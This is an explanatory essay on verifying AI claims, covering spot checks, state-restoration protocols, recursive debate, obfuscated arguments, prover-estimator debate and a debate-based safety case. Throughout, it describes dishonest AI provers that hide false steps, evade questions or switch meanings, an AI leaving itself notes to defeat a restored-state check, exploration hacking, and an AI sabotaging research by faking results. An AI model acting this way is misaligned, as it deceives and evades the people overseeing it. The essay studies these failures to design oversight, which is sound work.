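A single AI cannot prove everything. Chang and colleagues showed this in the 1990s for cheaters with unlimited computing power. A real AI has limited power, and much of cryptography relies on such limits. But in 2025, Annalisa Barbara, Alessandro Chiesa and Ziyi Guan proved that, with a random oracle, some computations have no protocol that lets a verifier check them with much less work than doing them, even if every cheater has to run in polynomial time. Chen and colleagues give the intuition that if the output depends on all of the oracle's answers, the verifier has to check all of them.

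The cheater needs no extra computing power because it can copy an honest AI. *Can AI Oversight Be Zero Knowledge?* (Chiesa, Guan and Yıldız, 2026) uses a cheater that runs the honest AI's program but gives it an altered version of the oracle. Suppose the hospital plan is safe only if a pharmacist would approve every substitute in it, and she would reject one. The cheater changes that answer to "yes" and otherwise behaves honestly. As in Chang and colleagues' argument, the verifier can notice the lie only by asking the pharmacist about that substitute.

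Chiesa and colleagues avoid this problem without a second AI by having the oracle digitally sign its answers. The AI can't forge a signature, and the verifier can check one without repeating the question. This would suit the regulator's licence register, since a computer can sign thousands of entries with very little computation. But the pharmacist would have to answer all 10,000 questions herself and sign each answer, which is the work the hospital wanted to avoid.

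### Robust computations

Chen and colleagues instead restrict the kind of claim. They call a computation ε-robust if its output stays the same whenever someone changes at most a fraction ε of the oracle's answers. If a verdict rests on 10,000 answers and ε is 0.01, no 100 changes can alter it, however cleverly a cheater picks them. (Stability, the related condition in debate, concerns small errors in probabilities, while robustness allows a few answers to be completely false.)

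The definition is stricter than it looks when later questions depend on earlier answers. Suppose the AI falsely says that the new distributor stocks a drug. The program then skips the questions about substitutes and asks about delivery dates instead. If the AI answers those correctly, the definition counts only one false answer, even though the program asked the wrong questions. A program is unlikely to be robust if an early answer can redirect it in this way.

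For robust computations, the simplest of their protocols has four steps.

1. The AI runs the whole program and records every question and answer.
2. It sends the verifier a short fingerprint of this list, which it computes with a method called a hash tree. It can later reveal any single entry and prove that the entry was on the list, but it cannot feasibly substitute a different one.
3. It proves that it knows a list with this fingerprint, and that the program reaches the claimed output when it uses the answers on the list. A protocol that Joe Kilian published in 1992 lets it do so without sending the list.
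4. The verifier picks 2/ε entries at random, has the AI reveal them, and puts those questions to the oracle. It rejects if any answer differs.

Kilian's method cannot deal with a pharmacist, but it doesn't have to. Once her supposed answers are on a list, working out what follows from them is an ordinary computation. If the output is false and yet follows from the list, robustness means that more than a fraction ε of the answers must be false. The chance that 2/ε random picks miss all of them is less than

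(1 − ε)^(2/ε) ≤ e^(−2) ≈ 0.135

and the verifier can reduce it by picking more. As with the random draws in the sum-check protocol, the order matters. An AI that knew the sample before it fixed its list could answer those questions truthfully and put its lies elsewhere.

The fingerprint protects only against cheaters with limited computing power. Chen and colleagues also give protocols that withstand cheaters with unlimited power, but the verifier has to do more work. Its computing time grows with ε times the total number of questions, and if the questions come in d stages, each depending on the last, the verifier has to ask the oracle roughly d times as many.

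Another of their protocols does not need robustness and asks the oracle only one question, but the oracle has to be a low-degree polynomial. The AI encodes its questions in one polynomial and the answers in another, and the verifier compares the two at a random point. Any database can be extended to a low-degree polynomial. The regulator could therefore offer its register in that form in principle, if it also answered queries at points that describe no actual company, but a pharmacist can't be extended this way.

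These protocols all assume that the verifier already has the program. For the hospital, someone has to write the 10,000 questions and the rule for combining the answers into a verdict. If the AI writes the questions, it can leave out the one about the hospices, and no sample of its answers will reveal the omission. Chen and colleagues list as an open problem how to check tasks for which people could not write the program.

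### Restoring a saved state

In October 2026, Guan and colleagues found a less resource-intensive way to hold the AI to its list. The AI is a program, so whoever controls the computer can save and restore its state. The verifier saves the state just after the AI has fixed its list, asks for one entry, and restores the state before asking for each further entry.

Without this step, the AI could use two lists. It could give truthful entries when the verifier was comparing them with the pharmacist's answers, and doctored ones when the verifier was checking that the plan's safety followed from the list. Earlier questions might reveal which check was under way. After each restoration, however, the AI has no trace of those questions. It receives a request for one entry, and its reply can depend only on the saved state and that request. Its possible replies to all requests therefore amount to a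 single fixed list, just as if it had written them all down in advance. (The saved state has to include any random numbers the AI uses, or it could reply differently each time.)

Guan and colleagues stress that the guarantee fails if a cheating AI has storage that the verifier does not restore. An AI that can write to a shared file or send an email could leave itself a note about the earlier questions. An agent that normally searches the web and keeps a notebook could do neither during the check. The hospital would also have to trust whoever runs the computer, often the company that sells the AI.

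The method needs no cryptography and works even against a cheater with unlimited computing power. Guan and colleagues see this as an advantage now that AI is challenging old assumptions. They cite AI results from October 2026, still under review, that would refute the exponential time hypothesis, a well-known conjecture about the difficulty of certain logical problems. They also cite a faster attack on elliptic-curve cryptography that works only if those results are correct, but neither finding is an attack on hash trees.

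Restoring the AI also saves computing time. On a standard task without an oracle, their prover ran about twice as fast as Flock, a leading cryptographic proof system, although both used the same underlying proof. One reason is that a cheater gets only one attempt per run when the verifier questions it directly, whereas a cheater using Flock can try proofs in private until one passes, so Flock needs a very large safety margin.

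Their definition of robustness is also more lenient, because a program has to be robust only in the case at hand. For example, a program that takes a majority vote is fairly robust when the vote is 65 to 35, even though it would be fragile at 51 to 49.

### Reading digits from six pixels

Guan and colleagues tested the protocol on MNIST, a standard collection of images of handwritten digits. Their oracle was a small image classifier that receives only six pixels of an image and identifies the digit correctly 59.4 per cent of the time. The program used it to test whether many random sets of six pixels from one image looked like, say, a 5, and took the majority result. The smallest version ran 256 of these tests and the largest about 67 million.

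The experiment used 50 images and set the soundness error at 2^−40, or less than one in a trillion. For a typical image, a cheater would have to falsify about 30 per cent of the answers to change the majority. The verifier therefore needed a median of about 76 questions, regardless of the program's size.

| Questions in the full program | Questions the verifier asked | Time to run the program directly | Verifier's time | Prover's time |
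|---|---|---|---|---|
| 256 | 76 | 0.00006 ms | 0.45 ms | 0.3 ms |
| 65,536 | 76 | 0.015 ms | 0.7 ms | 1.7 ms |
| 4.2 million | 76 | 0.95 ms | 1.1 ms | 58 ms |
| 67 million | 80 | 15.5 ms | 1.9 ms | 912 ms |

The verifier became faster than the program at about seven million questions. This comparison disadvantages the protocol because the researchers had computed the classifier's answers beforehand, so each question took only a table lookup. If a pharmacist needed five minutes for each answer, asking 76 questions instead of 256 would already save 15 hours.

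The experiment shows that the protocol takes a manageable amount of computation, but the task didn't need it. Guan and colleagues point out that the verifier could have estimated the majority without a prover by sampling about as many views itself. The proof becomes useful when a program does something more complicated with the answers or uses them to choose later questions, and this program did neither. The researchers also picked images for which the smallest program was already robust, so the results don't show how common robustness is. The prover was an ordinary program, and the timings assume that saving and restoring it takes no time. Restoring a large AI model would mean copying its state each time.

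### Three hundred checks on the hospital plan

With only 10,000 answers, the hospital could do without most of this machinery. The AI could provide the whole list as a file, and the hospital's own software could run the program on it in a fraction of a second. The pharmacist would then draw 300 entries at random and answer those questions herself. At five minutes each, that would take 25 hours, instead of more than 800 for the full list.

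Suppose the plan's conclusion can be wrong only if at least 100 of the 10,000 answers, or 1 per cent, are false. The chance that 300 random checks miss every false answer is then at most about 0.99^300, or 4.9 per cent. The checks therefore catch at least one about 95 per cent of the time, wherever the AI puts the false answers. If a single false answer is enough to make the conclusion wrong, the checks find it only 3 per cent of the time.

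| False answers needed, out of 10,000 | Chance that 300 checks find one | Checks needed for a 95 per cent chance |
|---|---|---|
| 3,000 | Almost 100% | 9 |
| 100 | 95% | About 300 |
| 10 | 26% | About 2,600 |
| 1 | 3% | 9,500 |

For a plan with a million answers, the pharmacist would still need 300 checks if 1 per cent of the answers had to be false, but 950,000 if only one had to be.

The same arithmetic can count against an honest AI. In the theorems, the AI can consult the oracle without limit, so an honest one never gets an answer wrong. In the hospital, it would have to predict the pharmacist's answers. If it gets 1 per cent of them wrong, 300 checks will find at least one mismatch about 95 per cent of the time, and the protocol will then reject a good plan.

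The pharmacist could allow a few mismatches, but only if the conclusion would still hold when some of the answers are false. Suppose the conclusion can be wrong only if more than 5 per cent of the answers are false, and she rejects the plan if she finds more than eight mismatches in 300 spot checks. An honest AI that is wrong 1 per cent of the time then fails less than once in 200 reviews, while a dishonest one that gives enough false answers to make the conclusion wrong passes at most about 3 per cent of the time.

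### One clause against two thousand

It is still unclear how many important claims are robust. Chen and colleagues argue that claims based on human judgement should be robust, because people make mistakes. They say a conclusion doesn't mean very much if changing a few people's answers would reverse it.

This is a good argument against relying on fragile reviews, since lawyers who misjudged one passage in a thousand would make about two mistakes even in a complete reading of a 2,048-passage contract. But it doesn't show that the claims people care about are robust. Chen and colleagues open their own paper with the example of a contract in which every passage has to be correct, and one bad passage makes that claim false. A clause that lets the distributor cancel without notice is just as harmful when the other 2,047 are fair. A dishonest drafter can also choose the one passage that matters,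 whereas people's mistakes fall more or less anywhere.

Claims about proportions suit spot checks much better. Suppose the plan includes 4,000 substitutions, and the AI claims that pharmacists would accept at least 95 per cent of them. If they would accept only 90 per cent, the AI has to falsify 200 answers, and 60 random checks will catch at least one about 95 per cent of the time. If they would accept 94.9 per cent, the AI has to falsify only four answers, and the checks will probably miss them, but the claim is then only slightly exaggerated. However, the claim still allows 200 unacceptable substitutions, and one of them could be the epilepsy drug.

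Chen and colleagues suggest that redundancy could make many tasks robust, for example by rephrasing a question or asking several people and taking the majority answer. They leave open how to turn this into a theorem. Redundancy helps when many answers bear on the same conclusion. Each set of six pixels was weak evidence about the digit, but there were so many sets that a cheater had to falsify nearly a third of them. The hospital could likewise ask 1,000 pharmacists about the epilepsy substitute. If nearly all would reject it, the AI would have to falsify almost half the answers to report a majority in favour.

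Redundancy doesn't help when a claim depends on many different questions and one wrong answer is enough to make it false. Let c be the number of questions, and suppose the program asks each one k times and takes the majority. A cheater needs just over k/2 lies on one question, out of ck answers in all, so the fraction it has to falsify is about

(k/2) / (ck) = 1/(2c)

Collecting several answers for each passage makes the review harder to check, because a cheater only has to falsify a majority of the answers for one passage. With 2,000 passages and one answer for each, the cheater needs one lie in 2,000 answers, and the verifier needs 1,900 checks for a 95 per cent chance of finding it. With five answers for each, the cheater needs three lies in 10,000, and the verifier needs about 6,300 checks for the same chance of finding at least one. Repetition still reduces honest mistakes. If each lawyer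 is independently wrong 10 per cent of the time, a majority of five is wrong less than 1 per cent of the time.

Overlapping questions would spread a single fault over many answers, somewhat as algebra does in the sum-check protocol. The program could ask whether a random half of the contract contains anything unacceptable, and repeat this with different halves. If there is one bad passage, the true answer is "yes" about half of the time, so the AI would have to lie that often to hide it, and five checks would catch a lie with a probability of about 97 per cent. But each check means reading 1,024 passages, so five checks take two and a half times as long as reading the contract once. If each check covers a random tenth of the contract instead, a 95 per cent chance of catching a lie takes 29 checks, which is nearly three readings of the whole contract.

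If the pharmacist knows which few answers could make the plan fail, she can check those herself by looking up the distributor's licence and judging the epilepsy substitute. She can then use random checks for the answers that matter only in aggregate. This doesn't work if any one of several thousand answers could be decisive and nobody can tell which. It also doesn't help with the winter deliveries, because the oracle has no answer to compare with the AI's until January.

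## Arguments whose false step nobody can find

Random checks will usually miss a single false answer among several thousand, even when that one answer is enough to make a plan unsafe. A second AI that knows where the false answer is can point to it, as the critic did with passage 1,207 of the contract. But an AI can be sure that a conclusion is wrong without being able to identify the false step.

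This is a serious problem for recursive debate, which Irving and colleagues had in mind from the start. Recursive debate generalizes the way the critic narrowed the drafter's count of approved passages down to a single passage. The prover splits its claim into a few subclaims that together imply it, the opponent picks one it believes is false, and they repeat this until a person can judge the remaining claim. With ten subclaims at each of ten levels, the full argument has ten billion final claims, and the person judges only one. This works because the opponent steers the debate towards the error. If only one final claim is false and the opponent has to guess, its chance of reaching that claim is one in ten billion.

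### Physics puzzles with human debaters

Beth Barnes, Paul Christiano and others at OpenAI tested debate in 2019 and 2020 with people playing the AIs. They used short puzzles from the book *Thinking Physics*, such as whether the water level changes when a floating ice cube containing a large air bubble melts. (It stays the same, because floating ice displaces its own weight in water.) One expert honestly defended the right answer and another defended a wrong one. *Writeup* set the target that a non-expert judge should pick the right answer more than 90 per cent of the time after reading for at most ten minutes. To find careful judges who were not physicists, the team accepted only people who answered all five questions on a reasoning test correctly and got at least one easy physics question wrong.

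In the first debates, the debaters wrote whatever they liked. Dishonest debaters dodged questions, pretended not to understand them and steered attention away from their weak points. Even able, motivated judges who spent about an hour on a debate could not reliably pick the right answer. The team therefore introduced rounds in which each side made two to four short claims and objected to the other side's claims. The next round then dealt with one disputed objection. The team also used cross-examination to stop debaters from changing what they had meant. Since nobody can copy a person, a teammate who had seen only the earlier part of the debate answered the questions.

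These rules dealt with the evasions, but Barnes and Christiano report in *Debate update* that dishonest debaters could often build an argument with a fatal error that the honest debater could not locate. The two researchers call this an obfuscated argument, and they constructed one for every physics question they were studying.

Their recipe starts with a subclaim that is probably true if the debater's answer is right and has about an even chance of being true if the answer is wrong. The debater argues that the subclaim is true and that it implies the answer, then defends both claims in the same way. After enough repetitions, the debater either is defending something true or has collected enough false assumptions to "prove" the wrong answer.

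A version in pure logic shows how well this hides the error. Suppose F is false, and A is a claim that neither side knows to be true or false. The dishonest debater asserts "A" and "if A, then F". Exactly one of these is false, but neither side can tell which without knowing whether A is true. The debater can split each statement again using another unknown claim, giving four statements, one of them false. After ten rounds of splitting, only one of the 1,024 statements is false.

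An honest argument can look much the same to a judge as one with a hidden false step. Barnes and Christiano had written out less than half of one honest argument and already had around 30 claims. The largest disagreement about any final claim was between probabilities of roughly 100 per cent and 96 per cent. The judge often had to be at least 99 per cent sure of a physics claim to side with the honest debater. The dishonest debater can also attack an honest argument by saying that it must contain an error somewhere.

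Barnes and Christiano concluded that a judge can trust an argument only if it is small enough to search for a flaw or robust enough that it would take many flaws to make it fail. They thought many important decisions could not be justified by either kind of argument, and they had no solution.

The experiments show that skilled people can produce such arguments in ordinary language, but they don't measure how often an expert new to an argument would fail to find the flaw. When a reader asked whether the team had shown the arguments to other experts, the reply was "not systematically". Barnes and colleagues also published no success rates for the judges.

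### A factor that nobody can locate

Arithmetic gives a cleaner example, because a quick test can show that a number is not prime without finding its factors. By a theorem of Fermat's, if 91 were prime, 2⁹⁰ would leave a remainder of 1 when divided by 91. It leaves 64, so 91 is not prime, but the calculation does not show that its factors are 7 and 13.

Anyone can find the factors of a number as small as 91 by trying small divisors. RSA-2048 is a 617-digit number that its creators made by multiplying two large primes, and nobody has published those primes. A computer can quickly show that RSA-2048 is not prime by using the Miller–Rabin test.

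Suppose a dishonest prover claims that RSA-2048 is prime. It divides the numbers from 2 up to the square root, which has 309 digits, into ten intervals and claims that none of them contains a factor. The opponent knows that exactly one of these ten claims is false, but to say which one, it would have to know roughly how large the smaller of the two prime factors is. It guesses an interval, the prover divides that into ten, and after about 308 rounds they reach a single number. The chance that the opponent has guessed right every time is about 1 in 10³⁰⁸. Otherwise, the judge divides RSA-2048 by that number, finds a remainder and declares the prover the winner.

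The prover doesn't need to know the factors either. If both AIs had unlimited computing power, as in the 2018 theorem, the opponent would work out the factors and win. Barnes and Christiano don't think this trick would fool a judge in practice, since an honest debater could explain why finding factors is so much harder than testing whether they exist. In their physics debates, the difference between an honest argument and an obfuscated one was harder to explain.

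### Answers that the AI knows and people do not

*Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* uses two oracles to describe the problem: human judgement and the AI's trained intuition. Each may answer "yes", "no" or "I don't know". The AI's oracle can answer every question that people can and some that they can't. Any of its answers can be expanded into a longer series of steps that people can judge.

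In the earlier example, 100,000 AI steps become 10 billion when each is expanded for people. In a debate with two levels, the prover writes out the 100,000 steps, the opponent picks one, and the prover expands only that one into another 100,000, for a total of 200,000 steps.

A dishonest prover can ruin this by filling its argument with questions that the AI's own oracle answers with "I don't know", and asserting an answer to each. If one of the 100,000 assertions is false, the opponent can't tell which one and has to go through all 10 billion steps.

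The opponent might defend against this by setting a trap. It multiplies two secret primes and asks a fresh copy of the prover whether the product has a factor in a certain interval. The opponent knows the answer, so it can catch a prover that only pretends to know. But the opponent needs a trap question that looks just like those in the debate, and it needs the answer too. For some puzzles based on cryptographic hash functions, producing such a question with its answer is as hard as solving the puzzle. The prover could also truthfully say that it doesn't know the answer to the trap question, which proves little unless someone can show that this question is as hard as the one in the debate.

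### Betting on probabilities

*Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025) presents a different solution, which Brown-Cohen and Irving developed with Georgios Piliouras. The opponent becomes an estimator, which only has to say how likely each subclaim is to be true and doesn't have to find the false step. The prover has to show where those probabilities are wrong.

1. The prover answers the main question, and the estimator gives a probability that the claim is true. A random draw with that probability produces "true" or "false". If the draw matches the prover's answer, the prover earns a small payment.
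2. The prover says whether the estimator's probability is too low, too high or about right. Then it splits the claim into subclaims.
3. The estimator gives a probability for each subclaim, and random draws decide which ones count as true for now. A rule agreed in advance turns these results into a verdict on the claim.
4. The prover compares this verdict with the probability from step 2. It gains if the difference is in the direction it predicted and loses if it is in the other direction.
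5. The prover chooses one subclaim, usually the one whose probability it thinks is furthest off, and the two AIs repeat steps 2 to 4 with it.
6. At the last level a person judges the chosen subclaim, and this judgement replaces the random verdict.

The estimator loses whatever the prover gains. If the estimator says 0.7 and the prover says "too low", the prover gains 1 − 0.7 = 0.3 if the person judges the subclaim true and loses 0.7 if the person judges it false. The stakes are highest at this last level and shrink by a factor of ρ (rho) with every level above it. The choice of ρ depends on how errors in the subclaims affect the conclusion.

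### Stability

A split is ρ-stable if errors of at most ε in the subclaims' probabilities, in any combination, cause an error of at most ρε in the conclusion's probability. Errors are measured from the true answers.

Suppose eight of 12 studies support the claim that the epilepsy substitute works as well as the old drug, and the agreed rule is to accept the claim if more than half of the studies support it. At least two of the eight would have to be wrong to reverse the conclusion. An estimator could assign a 20 per cent chance to two of the eight being wrong, with every pair equally likely. Each of the eight then has a 5 per cent chance of being wrong (20 per cent × 2/8), but the conclusion has a 20 per cent chance. The conclusion is four times as likely to be wrong as each study, and no other combination of errors gives a higher ratio, so ρ = 4. Li, Xun and colleagues (2026) get the same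 value in *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* for a large body of research in which two-thirds of the papers support a claim.

The value of ρ depends on how large the majority is. If all 12 studies support the substitute, six have to be wrong to remove the majority, and ρ is 2. If only seven support it, one error is enough, and ρ is 7.

This definition dates from July 2026, when the protocol's designers corrected an error in their main theorem. The 2025 definition required errors to shrink between the subclaims and the conclusion they support, and the main theorem required them to shrink by at least half. The 2025 definition also limited the error in each probability conditional on the answers already drawn, so it did not cover an estimator whose errors tend to occur together. In the example of the eight studies, independent errors of 5 per cent each would put the conclusion off by about 6 per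 cent, but errors that occur in pairs would put it off by 20 per cent. The new definition uses the overall probability of each subclaim, allows any pattern of errors and lets errors grow by a factor of ρ.

The correction also makes it harder to achieve stability by adding evidence. In 2025 the designers proved that an argument has a stable version if enough independent evidence supports every judgement it needs, because a majority vote cancels out scattered mistakes. Under the new definition, a claim that all 2,000 passages of a contract are acceptable has a ρ of 2,000. As with spot checks, repeating the questions makes this worse. Deciding each passage by a majority vote of five raises ρ to about 3,300, because three false votes on one passage are enough to reverse the conclusion. Even under the old definition, someone had to know that the evidence was independent, and no number of questions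 to the judge could establish that.

### What a lie costs

The example of the 12 studies shows how the payments discourage the estimator from lying in a debate with a single split. The substitute works as well as the old drug, and the prover says so. With ρ = 4, the stakes are 1/16 for the first payment, 1/4 for the comparison in step 4 and 1 for the human judgement. The estimator can tell the truth, or it can claim that the substitute has only a 20 per cent chance of working. If it lies, it can then either admit that all eight studies are sound or say that two of them are wrong 80 per cent of the time.

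| Prover's average gain | Estimator honest | Lies about the substitute only | Lies about the studies too |
|---|---|---|---|
| First payment | 0.0625 | 0.0125 | 0.0125 |
| Comparison in step 4 | 0 | 0.2 | 0 |
| Human judgement | 0 | 0 | 0.2 |
| Total | 0.0625 | 0.2125 | 0.2125 |

An estimator that rates the studies as sound contradicts its own first figure and is penalised at once. To keep its estimates consistent, it must give each supporting study a 20 per cent chance of being wrong, and it is then penalised when a person judges one. Misreporting reduces the first penalty by 0.05 but adds 0.2 later. More levels let the estimator delay the penalty, but the stakes rise fast enough to cancel any advantage. The argument must also be stable, because if tiny errors in the studies could reverse the conclusion, the estimator could misreport the conclusion with almost no penalty.

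Suppose the prover falsely says that RSA-2048 has no factors. The estimator knows from the quick test that this is false, and gives the claim a probability close to zero. When the prover offers ten intervals, the estimator doesn't have to find the bad one. If every interval seems equally likely to contain the factor, it gives each a 90 per cent chance of being free of factors. The prover then picks an interval and says that 90 per cent is too low. At full stakes, it would gain 0.1 nine times out of ten and lose 0.9 the other time, for an average of zero. It can gain on average only if it can tell better than chance where the factor is, and then its argument would no longer be obfuscated.

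### The theorem and the estimator's bill

The theorem has two halves. The completeness half requires an honest argument that is ρ-stable at every split and whose subclaims the prover can all answer correctly. If the prover has one, its average payoff is at least

1/ρ^(d+1)

where d is the number of levels of splitting. This holds against any estimator, however powerful. If the two conditions each fail on at most 1 per cent of questions, the guarantee covers at least 98 per cent of them.

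The soundness half applies to every prover, honest or not, and to stable and unstable arguments alike. For each prover there is an estimator of limited size that keeps the prover's average payoff below

(share of questions it answers correctly)/ρ^(d+1) + η

where η is a margin that can be made smaller by giving the estimator more computing power. Apart from that margin, a prover that is right 80 per cent of the time earns at most 80 per cent of the honest payoff.

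For ρ = 4 and d = 10, the honest payoff is 1/4¹¹, or about 2.4 in ten million. The margin η has to be smaller than this payoff, or a prover that always lies could do as well as an honest one. The theorem's limit on the size of the estimator grows with 1/η², which is therefore at least about 18 trillion. The limit also includes a factor of 2^(3q), where q is the number of subclaims per split, and for 12 subclaims this factor is about 69 billion.

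The whole argument has only 12¹⁰ (about 62 billion) final claims, so by this calculation reading them all would take much less work. The theorem does not show that the method saves any work in this example, though it gives only an upper limit and a far smaller estimator might do just as well. With each added level of depth, the limit grows by a factor of ρ² and the number of final claims by a factor of q, the number of subclaims per split. With ρ = 4, the limit grows more slowly than the number of final claims only if q is more than 16.

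The proof also shows only that a suitable estimator exists. It constructs one by repeatedly correcting the estimator's probabilities against the true answers, which nobody has, so training would have to find one.

Guan and Hou (2026), in *When Debate Fails*, made the first attempt to train language models this way. They had two copies of a small model, with about a billion parameters, debate questions about long reading passages, with a stronger model in place of the human judge. The prover learned to exploit the estimator's weaknesses, or both settled into uninformative behaviour. Guan and Hou blame a mismatch between what the game rewards and what training can find, and don't think the models' size is the whole explanation. They may be right, but models this small often struggle to follow the rules, and before training the estimator sometimes failed to give a valid probability. Guan and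 Hou also trained the estimator to match the stronger model's answers instead of to maximise the payoffs in the theorem. The experiment is weak evidence of how larger models would do.

### True claims that the protocol rejects

Completeness depends on stability but soundness doesn't, so an unstable argument gives a dishonest prover no advantage. If the only argument for a true claim is unstable, however, an honest prover has no guaranteed payoff, and whoever relies on the protocol has to treat the claim as unproved. Brown-Cohen and Irving describe stability as a requirement for usefulness, not safety. In the hospital, such a protocol would sometimes reject a good plan, which can also harm patients if the old distributor is failing.

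Splitting the argument into smaller pieces doesn't help. The claim that all 2,048 passages of the contract are acceptable has a ρ of 2,048 if the prover splits it into single passages all at once. If the prover repeatedly halves the contract instead, ρ is only 2, but there are 11 levels, and 2¹¹ is also 2,048.

In a comment on Brown-Cohen and Irving's post, Barnes praised the mathematics but did not think it should much change anyone's mind about whether obfuscated arguments are a problem. She had always seen the problem as one of completeness. Anyone can refuse every argument that might be obfuscated and so avoid being fooled, but in 2020 she was asking how to accept the long, fragile arguments that are honest. She thought the new protocol did not solve the examples she started with.

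### A simpler protocol, and a limit

Li and colleagues designed a simpler protocol for the same class of problems, and it is stronger in several ways. The prover splits its claim into subclaims and commits to an answer for each. The opponent then calculates the split's ρ. If ρ exceeds an agreed limit, the prover loses immediately. Otherwise, the opponent picks a subclaim at random and the debate continues with that one, until a person judges the last claim.

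The opponent doesn't choose evenly. It gives each subclaim a weight, so that the weights in any set of lies large enough to reverse the conclusion add up to at least 1, and it keeps the total weight as low as possible. That lowest total is ρ. For the 12 studies, each of the eight supporting ones gets a weight of 1/2, for a total of 4. Now add a second condition, that the distributor's licence is valid. A lie about the licence is enough by itself, so it gets a weight of 1 and the total rises to 5. The opponent picks the licence one time in five and each supporting study one time in ten. Whatever the prover lied about, the opponent has at least a 1 in 5 chance of landing on a lie. (The robust computations of Chen and colleagues correspond to the special case in which every answer has the same weight.)

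A false claim therefore survives one level with a lie still in play at least one time in ρ, and all d levels with a probability of at least

1/ρ^d

Repeating the debate makes it more likely that a person will see the lie. The table assumes 12 subclaims per split and ρ = 4.

| Levels | Final claims in the full argument | Chance that one debate exposes a lie | Debates for a 95 per cent chance |
|---|---|---|---|
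| 1 | 12 | 1 in 4 | 11 |
| 2 | 144 | 1 in 16 | 47 |
| 3 | 1,728 | 1 in 64 | 191 |
| 5 | 248,832 | 1 in 1,024 | About 3,100 |
| 10 | 62 billion | 1 in 1 million | About 3.1 million |

With ten levels, this is far below the estimator's limit in the older theorem. But each debate ends by asking a person a question, and at five minutes each, 3.1 million questions would take one pharmacist well over a century of full-time work. Three levels would take her about 16 hours, compared with 144 hours for the full argument.

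The new guarantee holds for every individual question. Under the older theorem, a prover that lies about one plan in a thousand loses only about a thousandth of its average payoff, even if the plan it lies about is the one that matters. The opponent's strategy is also fixed in advance, whereas the right estimator depends on which prover it faces. Honest play is therefore each AI's best strategy whatever the other does, and Li and colleagues expect this to make training more stable.

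They also prove that no protocol can do much better if it can only ask questions of human judgement. To be right with probability 1 − e, a checker needs at least (1 − 2e)ρ^d questions when every split has a sensitivity of at least ρ and no two final questions are the same. For ten levels with ρ = 4 and an error of 5 per cent, the minimum is about 940,000, so the 3.1 million in the table is within a factor of four of it. Using fewer questions than the minimum would require further knowledge of how people judge, and Li and colleagues find it implausible that anyone could "read the code" of human judgement.

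The limit applies to checkers that can't tell which subclaims are false. If the opponent can search the whole argument and find the lie, doubly-efficient debate still needs only one human judgement, however unstable the argument is. Both AIs must then do the work of writing out and reading the whole argument, which is possible for a contract but not for the factors of RSA-2048. Li and colleagues also assume that everyone accepts the rule for combining subclaims. A low ρ doesn't help if "most studies support it" is the wrong test for a patient who has been free of seizures for years.

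### Which parts of the hospital plan are stable

The claim that every step of the plan is acceptable is maximally unstable. With 10,000 steps, ρ is 10,000. A single decisive fact, such as the licence, adds only 1 to ρ.

The hospital could apply this to its 4,000 substitutions. If all of them have to be acceptable, ρ is 4,000, and random selection saves no work. Suppose instead that the claim is that at least 95 per cent are acceptable, and the true figure is 98 per cent. At least 121 of the 3,920 acceptable substitutions would have to be wrong to reverse the conclusion, so ρ is about 32. The hospital can then also require that the substitutes for 100 critical drugs, including the epilepsy drug, all be acceptable. That raises ρ to about 132, and roughly 400 checks give a 95 per cent chance of exposing a lie. These checks would take 33 hours, instead of 333 hours for all 4,000, provided that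 someone has chosen the right 100 drugs.

An obfuscated argument is most likely where the steps of the plan interact. Suppose the AI claims that no combination of five late deliveries would leave a ward without a drug it needs. With 10,000 deliveries, there are more than 800 quadrillion combinations. A second AI might be confident, from experience with similar schedules, that this one is too tight, but be unable to name five deliveries whose delay would cause a shortage. The first AI could divide the combinations into groups and declare each group safe, much as the dishonest prover did with the factors of RSA-2048.

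Changing the plan can be easier than checking that argument. If no delivery is ever more than three days late and every ward starts with four days' spare supply of each drug, no combination of late deliveries can leave a ward short. The pharmacist can check the reserves with a spreadsheet, but would still have to decide whether to believe that no delivery will be more than three days late.

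## Judges who make mistakes: a safety case for debate

If the pharmacist decides that no delivery will be more than three days late, her answer counts as correct in both a debate and a spot check. The theorems behind both methods assume that a person's answer about a leaf fact is right, but people make mistakes, and they often make the same ones. In *AI alignment is a human problem*, Voudouris, Roberts-Gaal and colleagues argue that researchers have barely examined human judgement, even though AI training depends on it at every stage.

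*An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025), from the UK AI Security Institute, sets out in some detail what else would have to be true for debate to make an AI safe. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe in a particular setting. Here the system is an AI that does research inside an AI company, and the danger is that it sabotages the research, for example by faking results. One copy answers staff's questions and cannot run code. Another works in an offline data centre for about 12 hours, on a task that would take a person one or two weeks, and sends back a paper. Staff then reset the data centre. The tasks exclude questions that depend on value judgements.

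### Four claims and the evidence for them

The argument rests on four claims.

| Claim | Evidence it would need | What could undermine it |
|---|---|---|
| Training has taught the AI to debate about as well as it can | A proof that good enough players exist, signs that training has levelled off, and evidence that the AI is not holding back | The AI avoids trying some winning arguments, so training never reinforces them |
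| When both sides debate that well, only a small fraction of answers are wrong | A proof that debate reaches the same verdict as the full argument, and trials of how accurate the judges are | False steps that nobody can find, unstable arguments, and mistakes that judges share |
| The error rate stays low once the AI is in use | Records showing that training continues, and often enough | The AI behaves differently in new situations |
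| At that error rate, the AI cannot do unacceptable harm | An analysis of how many bad actions sabotage would take, and of how likely the AI is to manage that many | Subtle harm that builds up over many runs |

Buhl and colleagues call the problem in the first row exploration hacking, and they don't yet know how to rule it out. One of their ideas is to keep training the opponent while leaving the prover as it is. If the prover's rewards barely fall, the opponent probably had no strong unused counterarguments.

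For the second claim, the sketch compares debate with an imaginary procedure that writes out every argument and counterargument and asks a person about each final claim. Debate has to match this procedure, and the procedure has to give true answers. To meet the first requirement, the sketch relies on prover-estimator debate, a protocol whose designers had to correct its main theorem in 2026.

The full procedure can also go wrong when every individual judgement is reasonable. An AI could use "in stock" to mean "in the distributor's warehouse" in one subclaim and "on the ward's shelf" in another. If each judge sees only one subclaim, nobody notices the switch. Cross-examination can expose this trick, but prover-estimator debate does not include cross-examination.

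The judges' own mistakes are harder to deal with. Buhl and colleagues expect random errors to cancel out during training, so they worry about systematic ones, such as a bias that most people share. They also assume that another AI will imitate the human judges, since people could not judge every training debate, and the imitation could add more errors. They expect getting good human input to be one of the hardest parts of the case.

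### How many mistakes a setting can absorb

The fourth claim allows the AI to be wrong sometimes. Buhl and colleagues cautiously assume that every error does as much damage as possible, as if the AI were choosing its errors to cause harm. Safety then depends on how many bad actions it would take to do serious damage.

Suppose the agent takes 1,000 actions in a run and each has an independent 0.1 per cent chance of being bad. If sabotage takes ten bad actions, the chance of sabotage is about one in nine million per run. If it takes only one, the chance is 63 per cent.

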